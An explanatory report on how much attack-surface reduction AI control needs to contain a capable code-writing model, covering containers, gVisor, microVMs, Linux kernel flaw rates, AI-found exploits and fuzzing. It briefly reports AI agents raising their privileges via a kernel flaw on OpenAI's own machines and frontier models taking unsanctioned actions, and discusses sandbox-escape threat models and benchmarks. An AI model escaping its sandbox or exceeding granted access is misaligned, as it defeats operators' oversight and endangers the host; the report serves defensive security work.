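# How much attack surface reduction AI control needs against a capable code-writing model

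## What stands between a code-writing model and its host machine?

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a computer runs programs that its owner does not trust. Language models that write software need one because they also run what they write. A coding agent, a language model with access to tools such as a command line, issues a command, reads the output and issues the next, often without a person approving each step. The host machine usually holds things the agent should not access, such as passwords, other people's work and the software that supervises the agent. Engineers protect the host largely by limiting how much of its software the agent can reach, which they call attack surface reduction. On Linux, the operating system on most servers, they commonly do this in one of three ways: filtering the agent's requests to the operating system (seccomp), answering those requests in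 a separate program (system-call interposition), or giving the agent its own small virtual machine (a microVM).

How much of this is needed depends on what one assumes about the model. The field of AI control makes the pessimistic assumption that the model may be working against the people who run it, and looks for ways to use it safely anyway. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, describes the field's aim as safety measures "robust to intentional subversion by AI systems", and lists AI monitors, human audits and ordinary computer security as examples. Researchers test such measures with a red team, a group that plays the attacker.

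Most of these measures assume that the sandbox holds. A monitor running on the host is worth little once the model can edit the monitor's files. The chance of serious harm is at most the chance of escape plus the chance of harm while the model stays inside. Tests of monitors help estimate only the second, so they can't put a number on the total unless someone can also estimate the first. Much more ambitious work leaves the same gap. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes mathematical proof for the layer of software that passes an agent's actions to the outside world, but only an operational audit for the sandbox, host operating system and hardware below that layer. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) state the general rule that a claim about a deployed system is no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs.

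### The path of one command

Suppose the model writes a one-line command to print a file. The agent's software passes that text to a shell inside the sandbox, and the shell starts a small utility to print it. The utility can calculate and change its own memory, but it has to call the kernel to access the disk, the network card or another program's memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls hardware and memory and enforces separation between programs.

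The request is a system call, which the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* defines as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Programs usually make system calls through a library function that copies the details (which file, how many bytes) to the right places in the processor and then triggers the call. The processor switches from running the utility to running the kernel, which has full rights over the machine. The kernel checks whether the utility may open the file, finds it, fetches the data and copies it into the utility's memory. The utility then resumes with the data, or with an error number if the kernel refused.

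For that short time, the most privileged software on the machine processes inputs the model chose, and nearly everything in sandbox design follows from this. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, counted over 350 system calls in Linux and treated each as a possible way to attack the kernel, since a flaw in the code behind any of them could let an ordinary program bypass the kernel's protections.

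### Where each technology puts the boundary

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system. It has its own list of running programs, file tree and network interfaces, but it shares the host's kernel. The print command therefore takes the path just described, except that the kernel looks for the file in the container's tree. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's guide, describes namespaces, the kernel feature that produces the restricted view, as "visibility walls" rather than security boundaries. Programs in the container can attack the same kernel that enforces its restrictions.

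Seccomp makes the kernel check each system call against a filter before acting on it, and refuse any call the filter does not allow. Almost any usable filter allows file reads, and an allowed call runs the same kernel code as it would without seccomp. gVisor's introduction to its security describes a workload behind such a filter as "only one system call away from host compromise". gVisor is a rival approach, so its developers have an interest in saying this, but the point is correct for any permitted call with a flaw behind it.

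gVisor itself, an open-source sandbox from Google, is the best-known case of system-call interposition: it places a program between the sandboxed code and the host kernel. That program, the Sentry, is a user-space kernel. It answers system calls as a kernel would, yet the host treats it as an ordinary application with few rights. If the model's code asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own and the host kernel receives no request at all. If the code reads a file stored on the host, the Sentry may have to make a read call too, but it composes that call itself and does not forward the one it received.

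A microVM goes further and gives the sandbox a real kernel, the guest kernel, which runs on virtual hardware with very few emulated devices. If the data is already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel handles the print command's system call itself. Otherwise it sends a request to its virtual disk, and the processor suspends the guest and switches to the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. On Linux, the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the host kernel, plus a program called a virtual machine monitor, which sets up the machine and emulates its devices. Firecracker, Amazon's monitor, serves a disk request by reading from a file on the host. If the model's code takes over the entire guest kernel, it is still inside the sandbox.

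The counts of permitted calls below come from Anjali and colleagues and date from 2020. The last column leaves out configuration mistakes, which can let a model reach the host without exploiting any flaw.

| Sandbox | What answers the model's system calls | Kinds of call that can reach the host kernel | What an attacker normally needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container with Docker's default seccomp filter | The host kernel | All but 44 of about 350 | One flaw behind a permitted call, or one in the container software |
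| gVisor | The Sentry | 53, or 68 with host networking, all made by the Sentry | A flaw in the Sentry, then one in the host kernel |
| Firecracker microVM | The guest kernel | 36, all made by the monitor | A flaw in KVM, or one in the monitor and another to get past the monitor's own restrictions |

### Attack surface, escape and root

The attack surface of a sandbox is the code and interfaces outside it that code inside it can cause to run. The gVisor project (2019) summarized the idea behind reducing it as "There are no bugs in unwritten code." Software that the model cannot cause to run cannot fail in a way that helps the model.

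How much of the attack surface a sandbox removes depends on how the surface is measured. gVisor and Firecracker remove 80 to 90 percent of it if we count permitted calls. But Anjali and colleagues also recorded which lines of the host kernel ran while each platform performed the same processor, network, memory and file tasks. Of about 806,000 lines, programs with no sandbox used 63,163, Firecracker used 77,392, ordinary containers used 90,595 and gVisor used 91,161. Isolation increased the amount of kernel code used, and gVisor used about as much as the containers it is supposed to improve on.

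Despite these results, gVisor may still be safer than a container. The tasks were benign, so the figures show which code ran in normal use, not which code an attacker could steer. A line of code that runs only with arguments the Sentry has chosen is also harder to abuse than one that takes the model's arguments directly. In addition, the software is nearly seven years old. Still, anyone who claims to have reduced an attack surface by 90 percent should state which quantity fell by that much.

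A model escapes its sandbox when it gains the ability to read or write data, or run code, outside it. This threshold is deliberately low, so reading one file is enough. Accordingly, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as a success when the model retrieves a text string from a host file that no process in the container should be able to see.

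Privilege escalation, unlike escape, means turning limited rights on a machine into full administrator rights, which Linux calls root. People often confuse the two, which is understandable with containers. A container shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw that gives a program full control will usually let it out of the container as well. In a microVM, the same flaw in the guest kernel gives the model control of only the virtual machine, which exists just to contain it.

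For the same reason, root inside a sandbox is not yet an escape. Many sandboxes grant it from the start because installing software often requires it. The Linux manual's *user_namespaces(7)* explains that a process can have full privileges for operations inside a user namespace (a namespace that keeps its own list of user identities) and none for operations outside. Such a process can change settings that belong to its namespace, but it cannot load code into the kernel or set the machine's clock, since those actions affect the whole machine. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, a root user in gVisor who changes the system time or a kernel setting changes only a virtual copy. Some containers don't use a user namespace. Root inside them has the same identity as root outside, and the protection depends on which privileges the container software has removed. Root also gives a program access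 to more of whichever kernel serves it, which increases the attack surface.

### The threat model

Traditional security puts much of its effort into keeping attackers from running code on a machine at all. That first line of defence is missing for a code-writing model, because its operators want it to run code. As Marchand and colleagues put it, initial access is no barrier, and the important question is whether the agent can leave its sandbox.

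In their benchmark, the model gets a shell in a Linux container, a network connection and, in most tasks, root privileges. The researchers tell it that it is in a container and must get out, but not which weakness they have planted. Nobody monitors the model, so it doesn't need to be stealthy, and the only limit on how long it can work is a budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Many runs cost about a dollar. The benchmark excludes hypervisor escapes, hardware side channels (leaks through the timing and shared state of the processor) and attempts to talk a person into helping.

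Real deployments are easier to defend in that an operator can log every command and stop a session, and a well-run sandbox has no planted flaw. But they are harder to defend in that they may last for months, with many copies of the model at work, and each copy can try again after a failure. Linux, gVisor and Firecracker are also open source, so a patient attacker can study their code.

A code-writing model may try to leave its sandbox for several reasons. Training may have given it aims its developers did not intend, it may be following instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page or a code repository, or it may have a harmless task and treat the sandbox as another obstacle to finishing it. The threat to the host is the same in each case. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, argues that a well-aligned model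 can still take a dangerous action if nothing around it prevents that, and that a hijacked model gains nothing if the system refuses the action. The survey concludes from the literature that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now also recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk uses of AI agents and warns that agents may discover weaknesses in their own technical controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In August 2026, after frontier models had taken unsanctioned actions, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (2026).

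Cloud providers have long faced a similar problem. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Firecracker* that the economics of Amazon's cloud business require many customers' programs to share the same hardware, and any customer might be hostile. By 2020, Amazon's Firecracker virtual machine monitor was handling trillions of requests a month under that assumption. HackerNoon's *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* distinguishes a malicious user who attacks another user's sandbox from one who attacks the host. Anjali and colleagues noted that Amazon had given each customer separate virtual machines, while Microsoft's Azure had put several customers' containers on one kernel, so a kernel flaw could expose one customer to another on Azure but not on Amazon.

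The technical part of cloud providers' experience carries over almost unchanged, because a hostile customer also runs arbitrary code by design and the kernel cannot distinguish a person's system calls from a model's. The attackers are different, however. A provider can assume that nearly all its customers are honest, that skilled attackers are few, and that someone who has found a valuable flaw will hesitate to reveal it by using it. If a model is working against its operator, every copy of it may be doing so with the same skill, and the operator pays for the computing time. A long record of safe operation with human customers is therefore good evidence about the sandbox but weaker evidence about the risk from a model. One advantage for the operator is the right to read everything the model writes, which a cloud provider normally lacks.

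### Three meanings of "enough"

People who call a sandbox secure enough may be applying quite different standards.

The least demanding standard is that the sandbox has no known open flaw. Marchand and colleagues rely on this standard to keep their own tests safe. They run each test container inside a virtual machine with "no known vulnerabilities", so that a model that escapes the container is still confined. An operator can check the sandbox against the public list of CVEs, which are numbered records of software vulnerabilities, and can look for unrecorded flaws by fuzzing, or feeding software large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. But the standard covers only flaws that someone has already found, so it leaves out zero-days, vulnerabilities for which no fix exists when an attacker uses them. A sandbox can also stop meeting the standard overnight, because the publication of a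 flaw opens a period in which attackers know of it and the operator has not yet installed the fix. That period is part of the exposure window, the whole time a flaw is usable on a given machine. Even careful designers can miss flaws. During the benchmark's development, models found four unintended routes to the goal, which the designers then closed.

Under a second standard, an attack must take more resources than the attacker can or will spend. gVisor's designers assumed that any system can fall given enough time and resources, and aimed to make attacks as costly and time-consuming as possible at every layer. Requiring two independent flaws instead of one is one way to do this. The standard works well against criminals, who have budgets and easier targets elsewhere, but it fits a model poorly because the model does not spend its own money and may have no other target. The operator would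 have to measure the resources an attack needs in terms of something the operator controls, such as the number of tokens, hours or attempts the model gets, and revise the estimate for each more capable model.

AI control needs a standard that states a low probability of escape over the whole deployment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists quantifying the success probability of the leading control strategies as promising research, and only a probability can go into the sum of risks described earlier. This standard is also by far the hardest to meet. If each session carries an independent escape risk *p*, the chance of at least one escape in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An operator who runs a million sessions and wants to keep the total below 1 percent must therefore keep the risk per session to about one in a hundred million, which no test of practical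 size could confirm.

The sessions share a model, a kernel version and a configuration, so they are not independent. A flaw the model can exploit in one session will probably be exploitable in all of them until someone fixes it, so it makes more sense to count flaws than sessions. The probability of an escape depends on how often exploitable flaws turn up in the code the model can reach, how long each stays open, and how likely the model is to find and use one in that time.

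## How often are exploitable flaws found in the Linux kernel, and how long do they stay open?

The Linux kernel has a long public record of flaws, so it is the natural place to look for the first two of these quantities, the rate of exploitable flaws and the time each one stays open. The yearly count of CVEs, the figure people quote most, is a poor measure of both.

### What a CVE count measures

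Command Linux, a statistics site, reports 1,736 kernel CVEs in 2023 and 3,108 in 2024, a rise of 79 percent. Much of the rise comes from a change in how flaws are numbered. In February 2024 the kernel project took over assigning CVE numbers to its own flaws. Until then, researchers, companies and Linux distributors requested a number when they thought a flaw deserved one, and many security fixes never got one. The kernel's maintainers think almost any kernel bug could matter to somebody's security, so they number nearly every fix that might. They also numbered fixes from earlier years, which may explain part of the 2023 figure.

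Under the new rules, the project normally assigns a CVE number only once a fix exists, so the count mostly measures repairs. It leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet, including many in the backlog of syzbot, Google's automated kernel-testing service.

A second rise began in 2026, and bookkeeping does not explain this one. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, tracks how many CVEs each version fixes. According to *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026), the average was about 500 per version across the 6.x series. The count passed 1,000 with version 7.0, reached 1,500 with 7.2 and was close to 2,000 by September 1, 2026. A new version comes out every nine or ten weeks, so 500 per version is roughly 2,700 a year and 2,000 per version would be about 11,000.

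Counts over shorter periods also suggest that the rate is rising. AKAOMA's *linux CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*, a third-party tally, shows 3,158 CVEs in the year to May 8, 2026, with 437 of them in the last 30 days. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026), a message to a security mailing list, Sultan Alsawaf of the kernel team at CIQ, a Linux distributor, counted 481 in about the first three weeks of July.

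| Period | Kernel CVEs | Pace per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,736 | 1,736 | Command Linux |
| 2024 | 3,108 | 3,108 | Command Linux |
| 12 months to May 8, 2026 | 3,158 | 3,158 | AKAOMA |
| 30 days to May 8, 2026 | 437 | about 5,300 | AKAOMA |
| July 1 to 23, 2026 | 481 | about 7,600 | Alsawaf |

The trend in Linux CVE counts is more reliable than the exact numbers. AKAOMA lists 11,617 Linux CVEs since 1995, while Command Linux lists more than 20,000 since 1999, so the two clearly don't count the same things.

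Much of the 2026 rise comes from AI tools that search the code. In a forum thread, *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), one participant objected that comparing versions is misleading because people searched the older ones with weaker tools, and today's models would probably find far more flaws in them too. That seems right, since the yearly count depends at least as much on how hard people look as on how many flaws there are.

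### Most of these flaws are useless for an escape

A kernel flaw helps a model escape a container only if an unprivileged program on that machine can reach it, it does more than crash the system, and someone can turn it into a working exploit. Most kernel CVEs fail at least one of these conditions. Many are in drivers for hardware that a server doesn't have.

Severity ratings depend heavily on who assigns them, so they help less with the sorting than they should. Cybersecurity Help's *Debian update for linux* (2026) rates 85 percent of the 399 flaws fixed in a single kernel update as low severity and 1 percent, or about four flaws, as high. Command Linux lists 42 percent of the kernel's 2024 CVEs in the high band. Alsawaf complains that the standard scores carry very little signal, citing Copy Fail, a flaw that let ordinary users become root on most Linux systems but scored 7.8 out of 10,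 similar to many flaws that affect almost nobody.

He therefore had language models sort all 481 July CVEs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet screened the descriptions, with a cheaper model to double-check, and set aside 214. Sonnet then read the fixes for the other 267 and dropped 204. A stronger model, Claude Opus, studied the source code behind the remaining 63, dropped 36, and tried to refute its own findings on the last 27. The final report listed nine as serious. Most of the nine concerned network storage or special hardware, and Alsawaf concluded that none needed an emergency patch on machines in general. The work cost about $192.

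That would make the dangerous share about 2 percent, and the share dangerous to a typical machine close to zero. But the July list also included CVE-2026-53362, which the models had set aside as already fixed and unreachable on older kernels. On July 19, four days before Alsawaf posted his results, that flaw was still open on an OpenAI machine, where OpenAI's own agents had used it to raise their privileges (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA later added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have exploited.

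One miss in 481 is not bad for a $192 screening, but the reason for it matters more. Alsawaf's models set the flaw aside as "already fixed" because the kernel project had fixed it in its source code, but the machine didn't have that fix. They set aside several other flaws for the same reason, including one in KVM that they considered a real memory error on the host with potential for escalation.

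### What bounty hunters have demonstrated

Working exploits are better evidence than ratings, and Google has been paying for them since 2020. Its kCTF program invites researchers to break into a test cluster and retrieve a "flag", a secret string that proves they got in. Researchers could attack any part of the cluster, but as of 2022 they had obtained every flag by breaking out of a container through a kernel flaw, according to Slashdot's *Google's New Bug Bounties Include Their Custom Linux Kernel's Experimental Security Mitigations*. Each success in this record is therefore an actual escape, unlike the entries in the CVE list.

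The rate of submissions depended on the reward Google offered. In November 2021 Google raised its rewards for kernel exploits to between $31,337 and $50,337. Vela (2022) reported that it received nine submissions over the next three months and had paid more than $175,000 for them by then. Google then raised the maximum to $91,337. Google (2023) reported that the program had received 42 kernel exploits and paid $1.8 million in total, or about $43,000 per exploit.

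The review also strongly supports attack surface reduction. In the preceding year, 60 percent of submissions exploited one component, io_uring, which speeds up file and network operations. Google paid about $1 million in rewards for these exploits, and every submission that got past its experimental protections used io_uring. Google responded by limiting the use of io_uring across its products.

The current version of the program, kernelCTF, runs a kernel in which Google has switched off io_uring and, in newer versions, a second component. Researchers still demonstrated 26 privilege escalations there in 2026 up to early November, or about one every 12 days, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

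Even that figure is too low, because Google's kernelCTF rules make only the first submission for each long-term kernel version eligible for a reward on that target. A researcher who comes second with a different flaw has little reason to submit it. Still, anyone who compared the kernelCTF record with the CVE list before the autumn of 2026 could reasonably have concluded that thousands of kernel flaws a year yield a few dozen usable exploits.

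### OpenAI's 948 flaws

That conclusion became untenable in October 2026, when OpenAI ran a pipeline of agents against the kernel. The agents used a model specialized in security work, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies as GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, reports that one run confirmed 948 local privilege escalation flaws and produced a patch for each, at an API cost of $1.2 million.

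*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how agents and human researchers divided the work. Scout agents picked promising stretches of code, and analyst agents searched them for suspicious logic. Triage agents then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in a virtual machine. Exploit agents tried to exploit the flaws that proved real and tested their exploits against the kernel's usual defenses. Human researchers reviewed the findings before sending them to the kernel's maintainers.

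The stage numbers come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) and a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), except for those in the last row, which come from OpenNET.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Stretches of code examined (2.8 million lines, about 7 percent of the kernel) | 5,034 |
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
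| Flaws reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Distinct flaws with a working escalation to root | 948 |
| Escalation exploits that also worked in the kernelCTF environment | 21 |

OpenAI's agents wrote 1,169 working escalation exploits, some of them for the same flaw, and another 291 demonstrations that leaked information without giving control. More than half of the flaws they reproduced led to root access. Alsawaf's models had judged only 9 of 481 flaws serious. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the two sets of flaws are different and his models were looking for emergencies. I would give more weight to the OpenAI results, because its agents tried to build the exploits, while Alsawaf's models mostly reasoned about whether someone could.

 

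The agents started with the rights of an ordinary local user on a standard desktop distribution, which OpenAI had left with its normal protections on. They were not in a sandbox, and a desktop lets ordinary programs use parts of the kernel that a container with a seccomp filter blocks, so 948 is not the number of flaws that would let an agent escape a container.

The kernelCTF result better indicates how much a smaller kernel helps. Only 21 of the escalation exploits, about 2 percent, still worked there, along with 25 of the information leaks. This overstates the benefit if the agents wrote their exploits for the desktop system and did not adapt them, because an exploit can fail on a different kernel even though the flaw is still there. Even if the reduction is as large as it appears, the remaining problem is serious, because one working escalation exploit is enough, and a single run produced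 almost as many as the 26 that kernelCTF's participants had shown all year.

Each flaw cost about $1,279 from discovery to patch, and the exploit alone cost $359 on average. Hacking contests pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for a comparable exploit, according to OpenNET. A long deployment can easily use a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens, so expense alone may not prevent an attack. However, a model inside a sandbox would have a harder time than OpenAI's agents, because it has no team of helpers, may have no spare machine to crash, and has to hide its work from the monitor.

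### Is the stock running out?

When the ten-day run and analysis ended, the kernel project had merged fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws. Another 43 fixes were in preparation, and people were publicly discussing 299 flaws. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, also puts the share under public discussion at a third. If the three groups don't overlap, there was no public sign that anyone else knew of the remaining 545 flaws, or 57 percent.

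The 43 percent that had surfaced could mean that the supply of flaws is limited. When separate groups search the same code and keep finding the same flaws, there are probably not many left to find. Researchers could estimate how many remain from the amount of overlap, but they can't calculate the overlap from the public figures, which mix OpenAI's own reports with other people's independent work.

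The comparison with OpenAI's previous run suggests that the kernel has a large stock of exploitable flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol for the same task and found 166 exploitable flaws for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. Three months later, after many more fixes to the kernel, the newer model found 5.7 times as many at well under half the price per flaw. If the kernel had been running out of flaws, they should have become more expensive to find. This isn't a clean test because the model also changed. A clean test would require the same model to search a patched kernel again. But the comparison does show that the July search missed most of the exploitable flaws that were there.

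The agents also looked at only 7 percent of the code. Scaling 948 up to the whole kernel would give more than 13,000, which is surely too high because the scouts chose the most promising parts and much of the rest is drivers. Still, some of the unexamined code runs on ordinary machines. Developers also keep adding flaws. Alsawaf's models, for example, dismissed a number of the July CVEs because those flaws affected only very recent kernels.

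On balance, the Linux kernel still had many unfixed exploitable flaws in November 2026. The number may well fall in 2027 in the code OpenAI searched, if the maintainers can keep up with the patches. For now, an operator who lets a capable model use a full desktop kernel should assume that the kernel contains such flaws.

### How old flaws are when someone finds them

Alsawaf's report gives the kernel version in which each of his nine serious flaws first appeared. The oldest dates from version 3.1, released in 2011, and the newest from version 6.14, released in early 2025. Counting from those releases to July 2026, the median age was a little under four years and the average was more than five. The sample is small and skewed toward old flaws, because the report left out some that affected only a few recent versions.

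Other flaws have stayed open for a similar time or longer. *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw that had been in the kernel for two to three years. Anthropic found that many of the flaws its Mythos Preview model discovered in various systems were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27.

The years before a flaw is discovered used to be fairly safe, because nobody knew about it and so nobody could exploit it. They are less safe if the attacker can find flaws unaided. Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the Singapore security firm STAR Labs who had never worked on the Linux kernel before, used AI to find the flaw that Mascellino describes and to show that it caused a crash. He planned to enter his exploit in a hacking contest, but an AI system called KyleBot reported the same flaw two days before the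 event. Eleven contestants had signed up for the Linux category, which closed after three had won. Lee still found blind spots and reasoning errors in the AI he used, and thought that detailed knowledge of the kernel remained important.

A sandbox that holds a capable model is exposed from the time the flawed code is installed on the machine. Publication makes the flaw easier to exploit, but the model may be able to find and exploit it before then.

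### From a fix to a safe machine

A fix takes several steps to reach a running machine. A developer adds it to the main version of the kernel, and maintainers copy it to the older versions they still support. Distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat build and test a package. The operator then installs the package and usually has to restart the machine, which interrupts everything running on it. Because Linux is developed in the open, the fix is public from the first step, so attackers can study it before operators install it.

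That waiting time used to offer some protection because attackers had to work out which of the many fixes mattered. Alsawaf's screening cost about 40 cents per flaw, and an attacker would pay no more than that to run it.

Most evidence on how long the wait lasts comes from individual cases. Debian's May 2026 update included fixes for flaws with CVE numbers from 2024 and 2025, which suggests that some fixes took at least four months to reach the package. In October 2026, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux still lacked fixes for a publicly known flaw in the kernel's networking code, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026). Anthropic had already exploited that flaw to run commands as root on some servers.

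The OpenAI case shows the last step in fixing a flaw, which is installing the patched package on the machine. CVE-2026-53362 got its number in July, so it had been publicly listed for at most 18 days on July 19, when OpenAI's machine was still vulnerable to it. Many companies would consider 18 days reasonable for a kernel update, but OpenAI had more reason than most to hurry because it was running capable agents on its own systems.

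### Four flaws in two weeks

In the spring of 2026, several serious flaws became public so close together that operators could hardly deal with one before the next arrived. Each could give an ordinary user root access on common Linux systems.

Copy Fail came first, in late April or early May. According to The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”*, the security tool Xint Code found it after someone pointed a language model at the kernel for "about an hour". The resulting exploit worked across distributions. When it became public, the main version of the kernel already had a fix, but many machines had no packaged fix to install. Users complained that distributions had not been given time to package it, and others replied that the distributors should have followed the kernel's updates more closely.

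Dirty Frag followed within days. The OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) dates the third flaw, Fragnesia, to May 12 and credits AI tools with finding it. A fourth, DirtyDecrypt, began circulating while Sean Rickerd of Red Hat was finishing an article about Fragnesia. He counted four major privilege escalations in roughly 14 days. An operator who updates kernels once a month could have been exposed to all four at once.

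Rickerd describes the four flaws as variations on one pattern in different parts of the kernel. He says that once researchers had seen the first, they looked for the same mistake in neighboring code and kept finding it. Flaws like these aren't discovered independently, and a fix for one can help people find the next. He warned that disclosures were now coming faster than many organizations could safely update large numbers of machines.

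Rickerd's test cluster was running a kernel with the Fragnesia flaw. He tried the exploit from inside a container on OpenShift, Red Hat's container platform, first with the default settings and then with progressively weaker ones. The exploit failed each time, even though the kernel remained unpatched, because other restrictions on the container kept it from reaching the flawed code. However, Rickerd tested only one exploit on one cluster, and Red Hat sells OpenShift.

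## What does fuzzing find in kernels and hypervisors, and what does it miss?

OpenAI's agents found 948 exploitable flaws in a kernel that was already one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Developers also fuzz gVisor, Firecracker and QEMU, and often cite this testing as a reason to trust these programs. How much trust the testing justifies depends on how a fuzzer searches.

### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

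Blind fuzzing, the simplest kind, generates an input, runs the program on it, records whether the program crashed, and starts again. This rarely gets far into a program. Suppose a program accepts a message only if its first four bytes have particular values. A random message passes about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so the code behind the check goes almost untested.

In coverage-guided fuzzing, engineers modify the program to record which pieces of its code run. The fuzzer makes a small change to a sample input and runs the program on the result. If the changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes, and otherwise discards it. If the program checks the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte runs a little new code, so the fuzzer can find the bytes separately. That takes about 256 guesses per byte, or roughly a thousand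 in all, provided the fuzzer is changing the right byte.

In kernel fuzzing, each input is a short program that makes system calls. Google's kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, builds these programs from hand-written descriptions of what each call accepts and which calls belong together, such as opening a file and then closing it.

The fuzzer also has to detect when something goes wrong, and many memory errors have no visible effect. Kernel developers therefore test a version of the kernel built with sanitizers, which are checks that report an illegal memory access as it happens. The kernel's own checks catch some other errors. If nothing signals an error, the fuzzer treats the run as normal.

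### Nine years of syzbot

Syzkaller appeared in 2015. Syzbot, the service that runs it continuously and publishes the results, has sent reports to kernel developers since 2017. *LLM-Assisted Fuzzing with Syzkaller* (Nogikh and Wang, 2026) reports that the total had passed 14,000 findings by autumn 2026. *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes* (Nogikh, 2026) puts the current rate at around 1,500 a year.

Developers fix bugs more slowly than syzbot reports them. In the first eight months of 2024, syzbot reported 1,479 bugs and developers fixed 530 (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2024, *Syzbot BoF (LPC'24)*). The backlog is hard to interpret because old reports are often for bugs someone has already fixed (Biggers, 2022, *Auto-invalidating old syzbot reports*). In June 2022, 577 of the main kernel's 888 open reports were more than a year old.

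The table gives more recent counts for individual parts of the kernel, taken from syzbot's *Monthly kvm report (Jul 2026)* and its counterparts for *virt*, *bpf*, *mm* and *net*. The counts exclude low-priority issues, and some bugs appear in more than one row.

| Part of the kernel | Open | Fixed to date | New in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVM | 7 | 68 | 0 |
| Virtualization drivers (virt) | 6 | 61 | 1 |
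| BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel | 11 | 330 | 0 |
| Memory management (mm) | 78 | 373 | 1 |
| Networking (net) | 56 | 1,759 | 2 |

Networking has had 24 times as many reports as KVM. The gap is probably partly good news for microVMs, which depend on KVM, because KVM is much smaller. But syzkaller also used to be bad at testing KVM, because random changes tended to break the guest before it did anything interesting. In *Syzbot BoF (2025)*, Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues describe a dedicated effort to fix this with better descriptions of KVM's interface and a small library inside the guest that random changes can't easily break. A month with few KVM reports in 2026 is therefore better evidence of KVM's security than a similar month a few years earlier. Still, the July CVEs that Alsawaf screened included a memory error in KVM.

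Even the bugs that syzbot finds may sit in the kernel for a long time first. *syzbot ci* (Nogikh, 2025) reports that the median time to discovery is 51 days, and that a quarter of the bugs take more than 291 days. These figures exclude bugs that syzbot never finds. Developers are also less likely to fix bugs found late. They fixed 52 percent of the bugs that syzbot caught within a week, but only 24 percent of those it caught after more than a year. Google has responded by fuzzing some proposed changes before they enter the kernel, which produced 105 findings between August and early December 2025.

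Servers often run older, long-term versions of the kernel, which have a worse record. An undated snapshot of syzbot's dashboard for version 5.15 shows 852 open bugs and 87 fixed ones. It also lists 132 missing backports, which are fixes that newer kernels have but this one lacks. Syzbot publishes bugs as it finds them, so attackers can read about the open ones too.

### Why a crash is not yet an escape

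A crash in a shared kernel stops the machine for everyone using it but gives the model no access to anything. To escape, the model has to control the bug's effect, typically by writing data of its choice into memory it should not be able to change.

The label on a syzbot report doesn't reliably show whether a bug allows an illegal write. A fuzzer stops at the first error, because it is designed to find bugs and the kernel is already corrupted by then. If the first error is an illegal read, the report describes only that read, even if the same bug would have caused an illegal write a moment later.

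Zou, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SyzScope*, checked 1,170 syzbot bugs with seemingly low-risk labels for high-risk effects, using up to eight hours of computing on each. Their tool let the kernel run past the first error where it could, tried variations of the original input on bugs that already had a fix, and then analyzed which further operations an attacker might reach. It found high-risk effects in 183 of the bugs, or 16 percent. Of these, 173 allowed some kind of illegal write and 42 could let an attacker redirect the kernel's execution.

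Bugs that syzbot had labeled as illegal reads were by far the most likely to be more serious than their label suggested. Of these 287 bugs, 137 turned out to be high-risk, compared with 46 of the 883 that had produced only warnings or general crashes.

The 183 bugs have not all been shown to be exploitable. The researchers sampled a few and wrote three working demonstrations that took control of the kernel's execution, but they did not aim to build complete attacks that would get past its defenses. But the tool also missed some high-risk effects when its time ran out, and it searched the unfixed bugs less thoroughly, so the true share may well be above 16 percent.

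Wrong labels can delay fixes. Syzbot once reported a bug that kernel developers fixed within 52 days, but the fix took more than a year to reach Android phones because nobody had recognized how serious the bug was. Attackers were exploiting it by then.

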